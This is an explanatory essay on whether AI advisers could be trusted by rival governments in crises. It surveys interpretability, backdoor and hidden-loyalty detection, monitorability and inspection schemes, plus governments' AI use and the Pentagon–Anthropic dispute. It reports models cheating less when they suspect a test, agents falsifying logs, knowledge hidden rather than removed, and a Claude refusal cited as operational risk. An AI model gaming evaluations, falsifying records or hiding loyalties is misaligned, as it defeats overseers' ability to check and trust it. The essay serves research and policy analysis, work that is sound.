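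A long record of good advice might justify trusting an adviser that nobody can interpret, but wars are too rare to build up such a record. An adviser that gave disastrous advice in 14 per cent of crises would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 20 crises without a disastrous recommendation. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 crises without one. The crises would also have to be similar and the model would have to stay the same, but suppliers now replace their models every few months.

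Forecasting questions are much more common, so an adviser can build a good record on them quickly. That record would show that the adviser was competent but not that it was loyal, since a saboteur would also want the model to forecast oil prices as well as possible.

### Proofs and judgements

In mathematics, nobody needs to trust the adviser. AI models can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before. The check uses no information about the model, so an invalid proof fails whether the model was confused or trying to deceive. A person still has to read the statement of the theorem to make sure it is the one they wanted, but does not have to know how the model found the proof.

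Only parts of the advice on war can be checked this way. In the border dispute, a clerk can work out the bargaining range in a minute from the adviser's estimate that state A has a 0.6 chance of winning. But nobody can confirm that estimate, even after a war, because A might win or lose at almost any odds. An adviser secretly loyal to A could say 0.8 instead and gain A about 20, and its calculations from that number would still be correct.

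Leaders could take less on trust if they made the adviser separate its judgements from the rest of its advice. Officials could then check the sources, treaty quotations and arithmetic, and ask other advisers about the few numbers that nobody can check. Examining the model's internals would be most useful for those numbers.

### What researchers can read inside a model

A large language model contains many neurons, units that each compute a number from the numbers they receive and pass it on. A neuron "fires" when certain inputs push its number far from zero. For years most researchers thought that neurons mixed unrelated concepts almost arbitrarily. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition model fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. So researchers trained additional models to untangle the mixture and studied those instead of the neurons.

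In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that this had been a mistake. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the cat-and-car neuron detects V-shaped outlines, and also fires for V-shaped flames. Cammarata's essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes neurons branching out into neighbouring ideas during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. He calls the audit behind these figures preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis.

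In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of neurons. The two figures are not directly comparable, as thezvi notes in *I Can See Everything*. A closer comparison uses the same model as the 2023 project, GPT-2 XL, though Cammarata's tools and probably his standards have changed since then. He now thinks that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of the model's neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. If the sample is typical, about 92,000 of its 307,200 neurons still lack a single main meaning.

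In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. Another AI model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and it was right 95 per cent of the time. This was a fairly easy test, because the alternative was random text. In a harder one, they switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based only on its description. The simulation repaired about 73 per cent of the damage that a replacement could have repaired. They also found that some neurons have several meanings.

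Anthropic published similar findings in November 2026 in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron adds the name John in response to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons had some connection with the fact.

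Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said Cammarata's work did not significantly change the big picture, and he thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely. He also objects that knowing what each neuron does cannot guarantee a complete understanding of the model. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which might be harmless alone but part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. This is the objection that matters for rival states, because an adviser's loyalty to the president would probably not sit in a single neuron. It might consist of ordinary concepts, such as borders, caution and the president's name, acting together under rare conditions.

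Some research looks for hidden behaviour more directly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models that had been given behaviours such as backdoors, in which a trigger changes how the model acts, through extra training. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original version, which helped an auditor find what the extra training had done. Of the research discussed here, this comes closest to an inspection for hidden loyalties, but it needs an original version that the auditor can trust. If the loyalty got in during the first round of training, both versions would contain it. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge instead. A supplier might therefore sincerely claim to have removed a bias towards its own government when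 the bias was still there.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe a set of the model's internal numbers in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the numbers from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. AI agents with this tool also did better than other methods at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without seeing its training data.

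The training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being truthful, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods. A government that distrusted the model would also worry that the translator starts out as a copy of that model.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months, including monitors for bad intentions that a model does not write down. Anthropic already runs monitors based on interpretability tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, as Smith explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Requiring leaders to use only a model that somebody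 fully understands would therefore exclude every capable model today, and two leading teams no longer focus on the research that would change that.

### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a president could ask to see it. This reasoning is often informative, but it may leave out what mattered. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute has found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than it expected. The written reasoning of the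 most capable advisers may therefore leave out the most.

A foreign ministry can test the adviser's stated reason without access to the model's internals. If the adviser urges withdrawing troops from a ridge because they are too far from their supplies, officials can ask again in a fresh conversation, changing the description to put the supply depot next to the ridge. If the adviser still urges withdrawal, with a new and equally fluent justification, the distance was probably not the reason. This would not prove disloyalty, because there might be several good reasons to withdraw, but the prime minister would know which explanations to discount.

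### When a model suspects a test

All such tests are harder to interpret if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also used interpretability tools to look for suspicion that Mythos 5.2 did not voice. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, the internal readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong contributor cheema complains that the company gives little idea of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or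 in which direction.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, an inspector who told such a model about the inspection might see only about a fifth of its usual misconduct.

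A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often "metagame", which roughly means reasoning about how they might be tested or scored. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This may be partly because a model that believes its skill is being tested might treat a warning as an obstacle to get around. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so an inspector might be able to tell which of two advisers was safer without knowing how safe either was.

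### Whether a network is easier to understand

Kaplan proposes to avoid most of this difficulty by making the network's shared problem-solving readable while leaving each agent a black box. If a wrong troop count led to reckless advice, a log of the agents' messages could show which agent supplied the number and which ones relied on it. A similar log attached to the intelligence report about the Chinese cargo ship would have shown the commanders that the report's central claim came from a chatbot.

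A message records what an agent sent, but it is no better a guide to the agent's motives than any other written explanation. Agents may also tamper with the log. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that investigators of a security incident found that AI agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. A network would need to keep its records where the agents could not edit them.

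There would also be too much for a person to read. If 1,000 agents each sent 100 messages while working on one question, reading them at ten seconds each would take about 278 hours. In practice, another AI system would do the reading, and the governments would have to trust that system.

Stricter rules about what agents may send would make the log easier to read but less revealing. If each agent had to fill in a form, the log might show that the agent responsible for military odds entered 0.6, which is the number nobody can check. Societies also care about motives. When a minister's advice happens to suit a foreign power, investigators look at more than the minister's memos, so Kaplan's comparison with human society does not settle the matter.

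### An inspection that rivals could accept

Two rival states would first need to know that the model they inspected was the one that would advise them. Engineers can compute a short fingerprint from a model's weights, and changing even one weight almost certainly changes the fingerprint. Each government could check that the other's copy matched, provided that it trusted the machine reporting the fingerprint. The tamper-resistant chips mentioned earlier would help establish that trust. The states would also have to register the model's standing instructions, because two copies with identical weights can give very different advice if one is instructed to put the president's interests first.

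The inspectors would need full access to the weights, and anyone with full access might copy them. The owner would want the inspection held in a guarded room, on machines with no outside connection. Each state would bring its own tools, because neither would trust the other's, and only findings in an agreed form would leave the room. Both would want the training records and earlier versions of the model, to look for changes. Each would also write its own test questions and keep them secret until the inspection, or the owner could train the model to pass. The questions should include the same crisis told from both sides and in both languages.

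Inspectors could not safely read the adviser's internal activity during a real crisis. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their translations of a model's internal activity can reveal things it has inferred about the user from the conversation, such as gender or occupation. Readings taken while a prime minister was asking for advice could reveal how badly she wanted to avoid a war, and the adviser could not mediate unless such admissions stayed secret. Most of the inspection would therefore have to use invented crises, which a capable model is most likely to recognise as tests. OpenAI makes its tests more realistic by reusing real conversations with the identifying details removed, but hostile governments would be very unlikely to share theirs, and the model would already know the outcome of a crisis taken from the archives.

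One compromise would be to seal an automatic monitor in with each copy of the adviser and let it report only whether a specified warning sign had appeared. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested something similar for checking AI projects. The monitor would need its own inspection, though a program that looks for a few signs should be easier to inspect than one that advises on everything. Each new version of the adviser would also need inspection, and neither side should be able to install one during a crisis.

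The two states would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as failure. Some neurons remain unexplained even by Cammarata's optimistic estimate, so a government that wanted to abandon the adviser could always cite one as a failure. A more workable standard would require one state's inspectors to show a specific fault, such as advice that changes when only the two countries' names are swapped. The other state's inspectors would then have to reproduce the fault with their own tools.

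## AI advisers that governments already use

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in giving AI a formal role at the top of government. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*. It would also advise the boards of all federal bodies and government companies.

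On 2 September 2026 the UAE Cabinet approved a more specific system, the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes 32 specialised AI advisers that assess each proposal's financial, economic, social and environmental effects. They compare it with the country's priorities and with good practice abroad. They also look up related Cabinet decisions and make a recommendation, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). After ministers decide, the system tracks whether departments carry out the decision. The September announcement does not mention the National Artificial Intelligence System, so the new system may replace it, add to it, or be the same project under another name.

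The 32 advisers draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources". The government did not say who approves these inputs and sources, though whoever does has a good deal of influence. If ministers were considering a cut in water subsidies, and the approved sources included the finance ministry's forecasts but nothing from farmers, all 32 advisers could miss the same objection.

Officially the system only makes recommendations, but its role could grow. At the same meeting the Cabinet approved an AI-supported system for issuing Cabinet decisions. This second system may only draft and circulate them, but the description is too vague to be sure. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* reports that in April Sheikh Mohammed had announced a plan to move half of government sectors and services to AI agents within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making".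 The government would also assess ministers on how well and how quickly they adopted the technology, which gives them a reason to follow the AI's recommendations and to report that they are good.

The official material contains plans and targets, but no results for the Cabinet AI Advisor. Gulf News' *UAE's next AI leap* lists some of the targets the Cabinet approved in November, including cutting the time for government operations by at least half and improving the quality and accuracy of the government's output by 90 per cent. The time target is easy to measure, but it is hard to say what would make a Cabinet decision 90 per cent more accurate. *Emirati experts* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, quotes AI specialists who expect the system to support ministers without replacing their judgement. The specialists belong to a national training programme, so this is not an independent evaluation,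 although one of them called for clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability.

Judging whether the system improves decisions would require knowing what ministers thought before each recommendation, what the system recommended, what the ministers decided, and how the policy turned out. Political scientists could study Cold War presidents because archives eventually released the records of their meetings. The Emirati Cabinet keeps its business confidential, so outsiders may have to wait as long for its records.

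The system's announced work, which covers government programmes, policies and legislation, is also not closely related to war. Skill at estimating the cost of a school reform may be little help in responding to an ultimatum from a neighbouring country.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania's experience is a good reason to be careful with announcements about AI in government. Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot to help people use the government's online services. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, made it a minister responsible for public procurement and promised tenders completely free of corruption. El País's *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that he also said the government was not delegating final decisions to it. The state's information agency, AKSHI, built and runs Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

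A year later, Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, in Uruguay's El País, summarises an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network in which the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development. Officials had barely finished writing the technical specifications. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who would be responsible for Diella's decisions, because the government never named anyone.

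Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that Diella's own development was not among the tenders in question and that the investigation is continuing. No court has convicted anyone. If the accusations are true, the people who built a system to stop corruption were themselves corrupt. Interpretability research would offer little protection against such corruption, because an inspector could understand every neuron in the model and still not know that somebody had altered the bids before the model processed them.

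Rama announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, in November 2026. He said losing bidders would be able to check the whole process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. That check is probably a better safeguard than anything inside the model. Diella seems to be heavily used in its original job, helping people get documents. In a video message quoted in 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the government's avatar gave figures of more than 3 million interactions with the public and 160,000 official documents. This work is useful but clerical, and the title of minister makes it sound like much more.

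### Chatbots in ministries and the armed forces

Other governments use AI less formally. As Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson consulted chatbots out of personal habit, with no formal procedure, and made the decisions himself. This gave the chatbots little formal power, but it may also have left no official record of what he asked or which answers he believed.

After the US State Department moved its staff chatbot to an older OpenAI model, a diplomat asking about a current crisis would have had to give the chatbot the latest news. In the most serious recorded failure, a chatbot error at US Special Operations Command Pacific nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese cargo ship.

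Armed forces also use more specialised software. In the background to their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues describe Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva systems, which combine data from battlefield sensors and recommend actions. They add that China and Russia, like the United States, are experimenting with AI in their command structures to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. This is evidence about how China and Russia might fight, but not about what their leaders or diplomats ask a model before a war, or which company's model they use.

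Israel's use of the Gospel and Lavender systems in Gaza shows how hard it can be to say what the human decided. Early reports suggested that operators had only seconds to approve each target Lavender proposed. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Suppose a commander accepts any target that a system rates as at least 90 per cent likely to be correct. If the ratings are accurate, about one in ten of the targets rated at exactly 90 per cent will be wrong. The commander has then made a single decision in advance about what percentage to accept, not a separate decision about each target.

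### The war with Iran

The clearest evidence of AI use in the 2026 war with Iran is in targeting. The US military's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines different kinds of data and uses AI to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2026 account by Manson, write that US Central Command used it extensively. Information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Before the war, 20 people in an American army corps using Maven had performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 did during the invasion of Iraq.

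The military says people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. How much this means depends on how long they have to think. One officer approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have less than a minute and a half for each. In practice, many officers share the work, and some targets, such as a known air base, need little thought. But a system that finds targets 100 times faster does not speed up human checking by the same amount.

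All of this happened after the United States had decided to attack, so it is not evidence for or against AI having influenced that decision. The account of the White House meeting on 26 February covers what Trump's human advisers said and kept to themselves, and de Waal's memo from Claude was an experiment he ran later. Trump had questioned Grok before the operation in Venezuela, so he could have done the same before attacking Iran, but that is speculation.

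AI could also have affected the decision without advising anybody. A president who knows that his forces can use AI to hit thousands of targets quickly may expect a shorter and cheaper war. That would narrow the bargaining range, so an AI system that only helps the armed forces can make war more likely.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

During the same war, the US government was in court over whether Anthropic could limit how the armed forces used its AI model, Claude. The dispute began with negotiations over a $200 million contract, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, without Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

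After the talks failed, Trump and his secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, designated Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. They took these steps on 27 February and 3 March 2026, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court described the government's record justifying them as "slim".

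Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August a California court ruled that one designation was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

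The appeals court's reasoning matters to anyone who hopes to put one adviser in several capitals. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) sets out the main steps:

1. The law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier that creates a risk, whether or not the supplier means any harm. The dissenting judge disagreed, and thought the law required malicious intent.
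2. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon that a possible operation would break its terms of use.
3. If the model refused to cooperate during a real operation, people might die.
4. It was therefore reasonable for the Pentagon to treat Claude as a risk and exclude it.

Anthropic had fixed the problem with the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The judges still thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

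By that standard, almost any supplier is a risk, since every supplier trains its model. The argument is even stronger for foreign governments. If the US government cannot safely rely on a model trained by an American company, the Chinese government has far more reason to avoid it, and so do some US allies.

The ruling also makes it harder to use one of the more promising safeguards, an adviser that refuses to help plan surprise attacks. Such refusals might persuade state B to accept an adviser shared with state A, but A's armed forces could see them as the kind of unreliability that the appeals court allowed the Pentagon to guard against. In April the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reports. Presumably he would also object to sharing it with a foreign government. A shared adviser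 could still have limits if A agreed to them by treaty, since they would then be A's own policy rather than a company's. But A could also keep a second model without those limits for its war plans.

The Pentagon had a reasonable case. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a commander does need to know whether a tool will work. The scale of the punishment is harder to defend, because the government could have ended the contract without trying to stop every defence contractor from dealing with Anthropic. That ban might also have affected other countries. Amazon and Google both work for the Pentagon and offer Claude to their cloud customers, so a foreign ministry that used Claude through either company could have lost access to it.

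In October the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. Anthropic has challenged the September ruling, so the law may change again, but the ruling may influence other suppliers even if it does. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* points out that officials can now use a law normally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against an American company whose restrictions get in their way.

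A government can also gain influence over a supplier by buying part of it. In June 2026 Trump was looking at whether the US government might take stakes in AI companies, according to Deccan Herald. If it did, other states would find it harder to treat those companies as neutral, even if the government never interfered with their models.

### National advisers from a few suppliers

Each of these systems serves one government or one part of it, and people formally keep the important decisions:

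| System | Task | Supplier | Who decides | Main known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE Cabinet AI Advisor | Assesses proposals and recommends action | Not named in the announcement | The Cabinet | An unnamed authority approves its sources |
| Diella, Albania | Helps the public get documents; its role in tenders is unfinished | AKSHI, with Microsoft and OpenAI technology | Officials, according to Rama | Prosecutors are investigating the agency that runs it |
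| Kristersson's chatbots, Sweden | Gave the prime minister a second opinion | OpenAI and the maker of Le Chat | The prime minister | Questions may reveal the government's thinking |
| US State Department chatbot | Helps staff | OpenAI, previously Anthropic | Officials | Had no recent information after the switch |
| Chatbot at US Special Operations Command Pacific | Analysed intelligence | Unnamed | Commanders | Nearly caused the boarding of a Chinese ship |
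| Maven, United States | Speeds up targeting | Palantir | Commanders | May leave people little time to check |

OpenAI's technology appears in three of the six, in Albania, Sweden and the United States. All three countries are in NATO, so this looks like an early form of one supplier serving a group of friendly governments. It is still far from a shared adviser, because the State Department's model, Diella and the public version of ChatGPT may have different training, instructions and sources, and nobody has set them up to reconcile their answers. A fault in the underlying models could affect all three governments, but they would not get the main benefit of a shared adviser, which is a common view that each knows the others have.

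The Emirates is trying to use foreign suppliers without depending on any one of them. In November 2026 it named 17 partners for FedAI, the federal government's common platform for AI agents. The partners listed in Emarat Al Youm's *بحضور حمدان بن محمد.. حكومة الإمارات تعلن الدفعة الأولى من شركاء منظومة* include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM and Emirati companies such as G42. The platform will also run open models on infrastructure under Emirati control, and the government wants at least 90 per cent of its AI agents to run on its own secure infrastructure, according to Gulf News.

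This should protect the Emirates from a sudden cut-off better than Albania's arrangement does, assuming that Diella depends on models its suppliers host. But the Emirates would still need outside developers for better models. Five of its 17 partners are large American companies, and the US government has just shown how hard it can press an American AI company that displeases it.

None of the six systems advises two rival governments. Officials on opposite sides of a dispute may well have asked the same commercial chatbot about it, since anyone can open an account, and perhaps only the supplier could find out. But neither side would know that the other had received similar advice, so neither would have more reason to trust the other's next offer.

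## Whether an AI could legitimately govern, and what people say about it

In all six systems, people formally make the important decisions. A system that made the decisions itself might prevent wars that no adviser could, because it could make states keep their promises. But it would also be giving orders to billions of people, and doing that well would not by itself give it legitimacy, the philosophical term for the right to give those orders.

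### The case for AI rule

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, imagines a society that finds a box of unknown origin. People give the box a goal and some limits, and it produces a policy. In rigorous tests its policies do much better than those of human experts, and nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how the box arrives at them. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

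His argument for using it has three premises. The first is that a society should judge policies by its own fundamental values, and that working out those values is the first task of politics. The second is that it should then adopt the policies that best serve those values. The third is that AI is better than people at finding those policies, at least for some scientific, social and economic problems. Sætra did not think the AI of 2020 was good enough, but he cites an early sign of promise, a system that designed taxes for a simulated economy and made it more productive and more equal.

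A machine might also lack the personal motives that lead people to govern badly. In one version of the border dispute, A's president was willing to fight partly because a war might rescue a failing career. A machine would have no career to rescue, so it would lack that reason to fight. Sætra adds that if machines cannot be moral, they cannot be immoral either, and some people would consider that an improvement on politicians.

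A single authority could also deal with problems that states cannot solve alone, such as the arms races that worried Bostrom. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has suggested an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers. It would protect humanity from dangerous technologies and delay more powerful AI until people had solved the safety problems.

Sætra's argument is harder to apply to the world than to one country. He leaves the choice of goals to each society's politics, but two states on the brink of war have no shared politics for choosing them. Suppose state A has 80 million people, state B has 20 million, and everyone wants the disputed land for their own country. An AI told to satisfy as many people as possible would give all of it to A, while one told to treat states equally would divide it in half. Each answer is best for its goal, so the two governments would start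 quarrelling over which goal to give the AI. They also couldn't test it as thoroughly as Sætra imagines, because there are too few wars to test it on.

### Reasons and a say

Even if the box worked perfectly, rulers might still owe people reasons for the rules they live under and a say in making them. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, gives the best-known version of this objection. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms shape and limit what people can do, such as software that chooses which taxpayers to audit. He is not writing about machines that seize power. His argument has three steps:

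1. Legitimate ways of making public decisions must let people take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. Relying on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon's warehouses. People used to shelve similar goods together, so anyone could find the books. Amazon then adopted an algorithm that puts each item wherever there is room and plots a route for the worker who collects it. This is more efficient, and the workers know roughly what the system is for, but they cannot find anything without it. Danaher fears that people could come to depend on algorithms for public decisions in the same way, by adopting one useful system after another.

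He argues that a state that respects its citizens as equals has to let them examine and challenge the factors behind its decisions, not just know roughly what a system is for. Developers could in principle build systems that allow this, but companies and governments often keep their algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that programmers struggle to explain, and each algorithm interacts with many others. Lazar (2022) similarly argues that the people in charge must be able to explain their decisions, and the computer tools behind them, to the community they govern. If one system ruled both sides of the border, somebody would have to explain to farmers in B why they had lost their land, and to farmers in A why they had not gained more.

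Sætra replies that most politicians don't understand how economists design a tax system, and that they judge it by its results instead. Danaher had anticipated this argument, accepting that experts already make many decisions the public cannot follow. But he sees this as a compromise that people should overcome if they can, and says algorithms may make it worse. Sætra's comparison seems fair for taxes, since voters who dislike the results can remove the minister, but it would be much less convincing if they had nobody to remove.

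Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to breaches of what the government owes the public. Algorithms do not seem to have such obligations, so Volkov concludes that critics of AI rule need a better argument. But the people who own and instruct the system do have obligations, so his reply would apply fully only to a system that no person controlled.

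Danaher thinks results matter as well as procedure. In his view, treating people with respect isn't enough to make a process legitimate if it clearly leads to bad results. He also takes seriously an argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that automation could protect minorities from officials' unconscious biases. So he would weigh the loss of understanding against any gains in fairness and results. By that standard, reliably preventing nuclear wars might justify a good deal of opacity, but only making treaties quicker to draft would not.

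Danaher doubts that the compromise of having people review the system's decisions would give the public much control. Nobody can properly review a system that nobody understands, and if only a few experts understand it, they become a new elite. He is also sceptical of giving every citizen an AI assistant, an idea close to Goldhaber's advisers for the public. Most people would depend on someone else to build the assistant, and the chess players who did best with a computer were those who deferred to it.

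Sætra would instead have the public debate values and let the machine choose the methods. This might attract people who now find politics too technical. He points to WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design an algorithm for transporting donated food. The service became more efficient and seemed fairer to those involved. But presumably they all wanted the food delivered, whereas A and B disagree about the goal.

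### Whoever writes the instructions

Unlike Sætra's imaginary box, any real system would have makers. He accepts that putting AI in power would, in a sense, put the companies and individuals who create it in power, and that most of them seek profit. He proposes a human council to set the system's goals and take responsibility for what it does.

That council would be the real government, much like the board in Forethought's scenario about the first AGI project. It might also be more powerful than any human government so far, because orders that went straight to machines might meet no resistance. An ordinary ruler needs officials and soldiers to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on this internal resistance, and that the founders of the United States assumed it would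 always exist.

*Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several ways that AI could help a small group set up a totalitarian regime. The AI could be secretly loyal to the group, or openly loyal to it. It could also improve the group's surveillance, or developers could succeed in aligning it with bad values. An inspection for hidden loyalties would catch only the first of these, so a system that openly served a tyrant would pass.

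People whose governments had no seat on the council would have the least protection. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) contrasts citizens with the users of an online platform, who have a contract with the company but no membership or representation. If one country's government ran the system, another country's citizens would be in much the same position as those users. The paper uses the term "authoritarian efficiency" for well-organised rule that nobody can hold to account or correct.

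Letting every state help write the instructions would partly answer this objection. But it would also create the stalemates that Forethought feared in a project under the United Nations. B's citizens would have a say only if their delegates answered to them, and many governments' delegates would not.

### Peace under an unaccountable power

Immanuel Kant wanted to end war, but in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he preferred separate states to one power that absorbed all the others. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls followed Kant and expected a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife.

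Kant at least expected the despotism to collapse, but it might not collapse today. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau argued that ancient empires lacked the technology to conquer and hold the whole world, and that modern weapons, transport and communications have removed this obstacle. An AI system that could monitor every district and enforce the same law in each would make collapse even less likely.

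Defenders of a world authority can reply that people already live under power they cannot hold to account. People in one country cannot vote on whether another uses its nuclear weapons. Bostrom has suggested that a singleton could strictly limit its own power, for instance to enforcing certain treaty rules. A system that only stopped armies from crossing borders would be very different from the despotism Kant feared, as long as it stayed within that limit.

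Whether this peace would be worth the risk depends heavily on whether people could recover if the system went wrong. Suppose that without the system, wars would set the world back by 20 years in the coming century, 10 in the next, 5 in the one after that, and so on, as states learned to avoid them. The total would never exceed 40 years. Now suppose the system would end war but had a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If a year of tyranny is as bad as a year lost to war, the expected loss is 10 years per century. The total expected loss would be smaller with the system than without it for more than three centuries, and larger after that. If the tyranny could last only one century, the total would always be smaller with the system.

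The comparison changes again if a war could destroy humanity, because extinction is permanent too. Even then, some people would rather risk war. The economist Bryan Caplan has written that perhaps "an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction".

### How a regime could become permanent

Every tyranny so far has been vulnerable to the ruler's death, quarrels among heirs, soldiers changing sides and invasion, but a machine might not be. *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, discusses whether AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. The essay calls its author's earlier case for this "pretty hand-wavy" and says it had little technical support beyond informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

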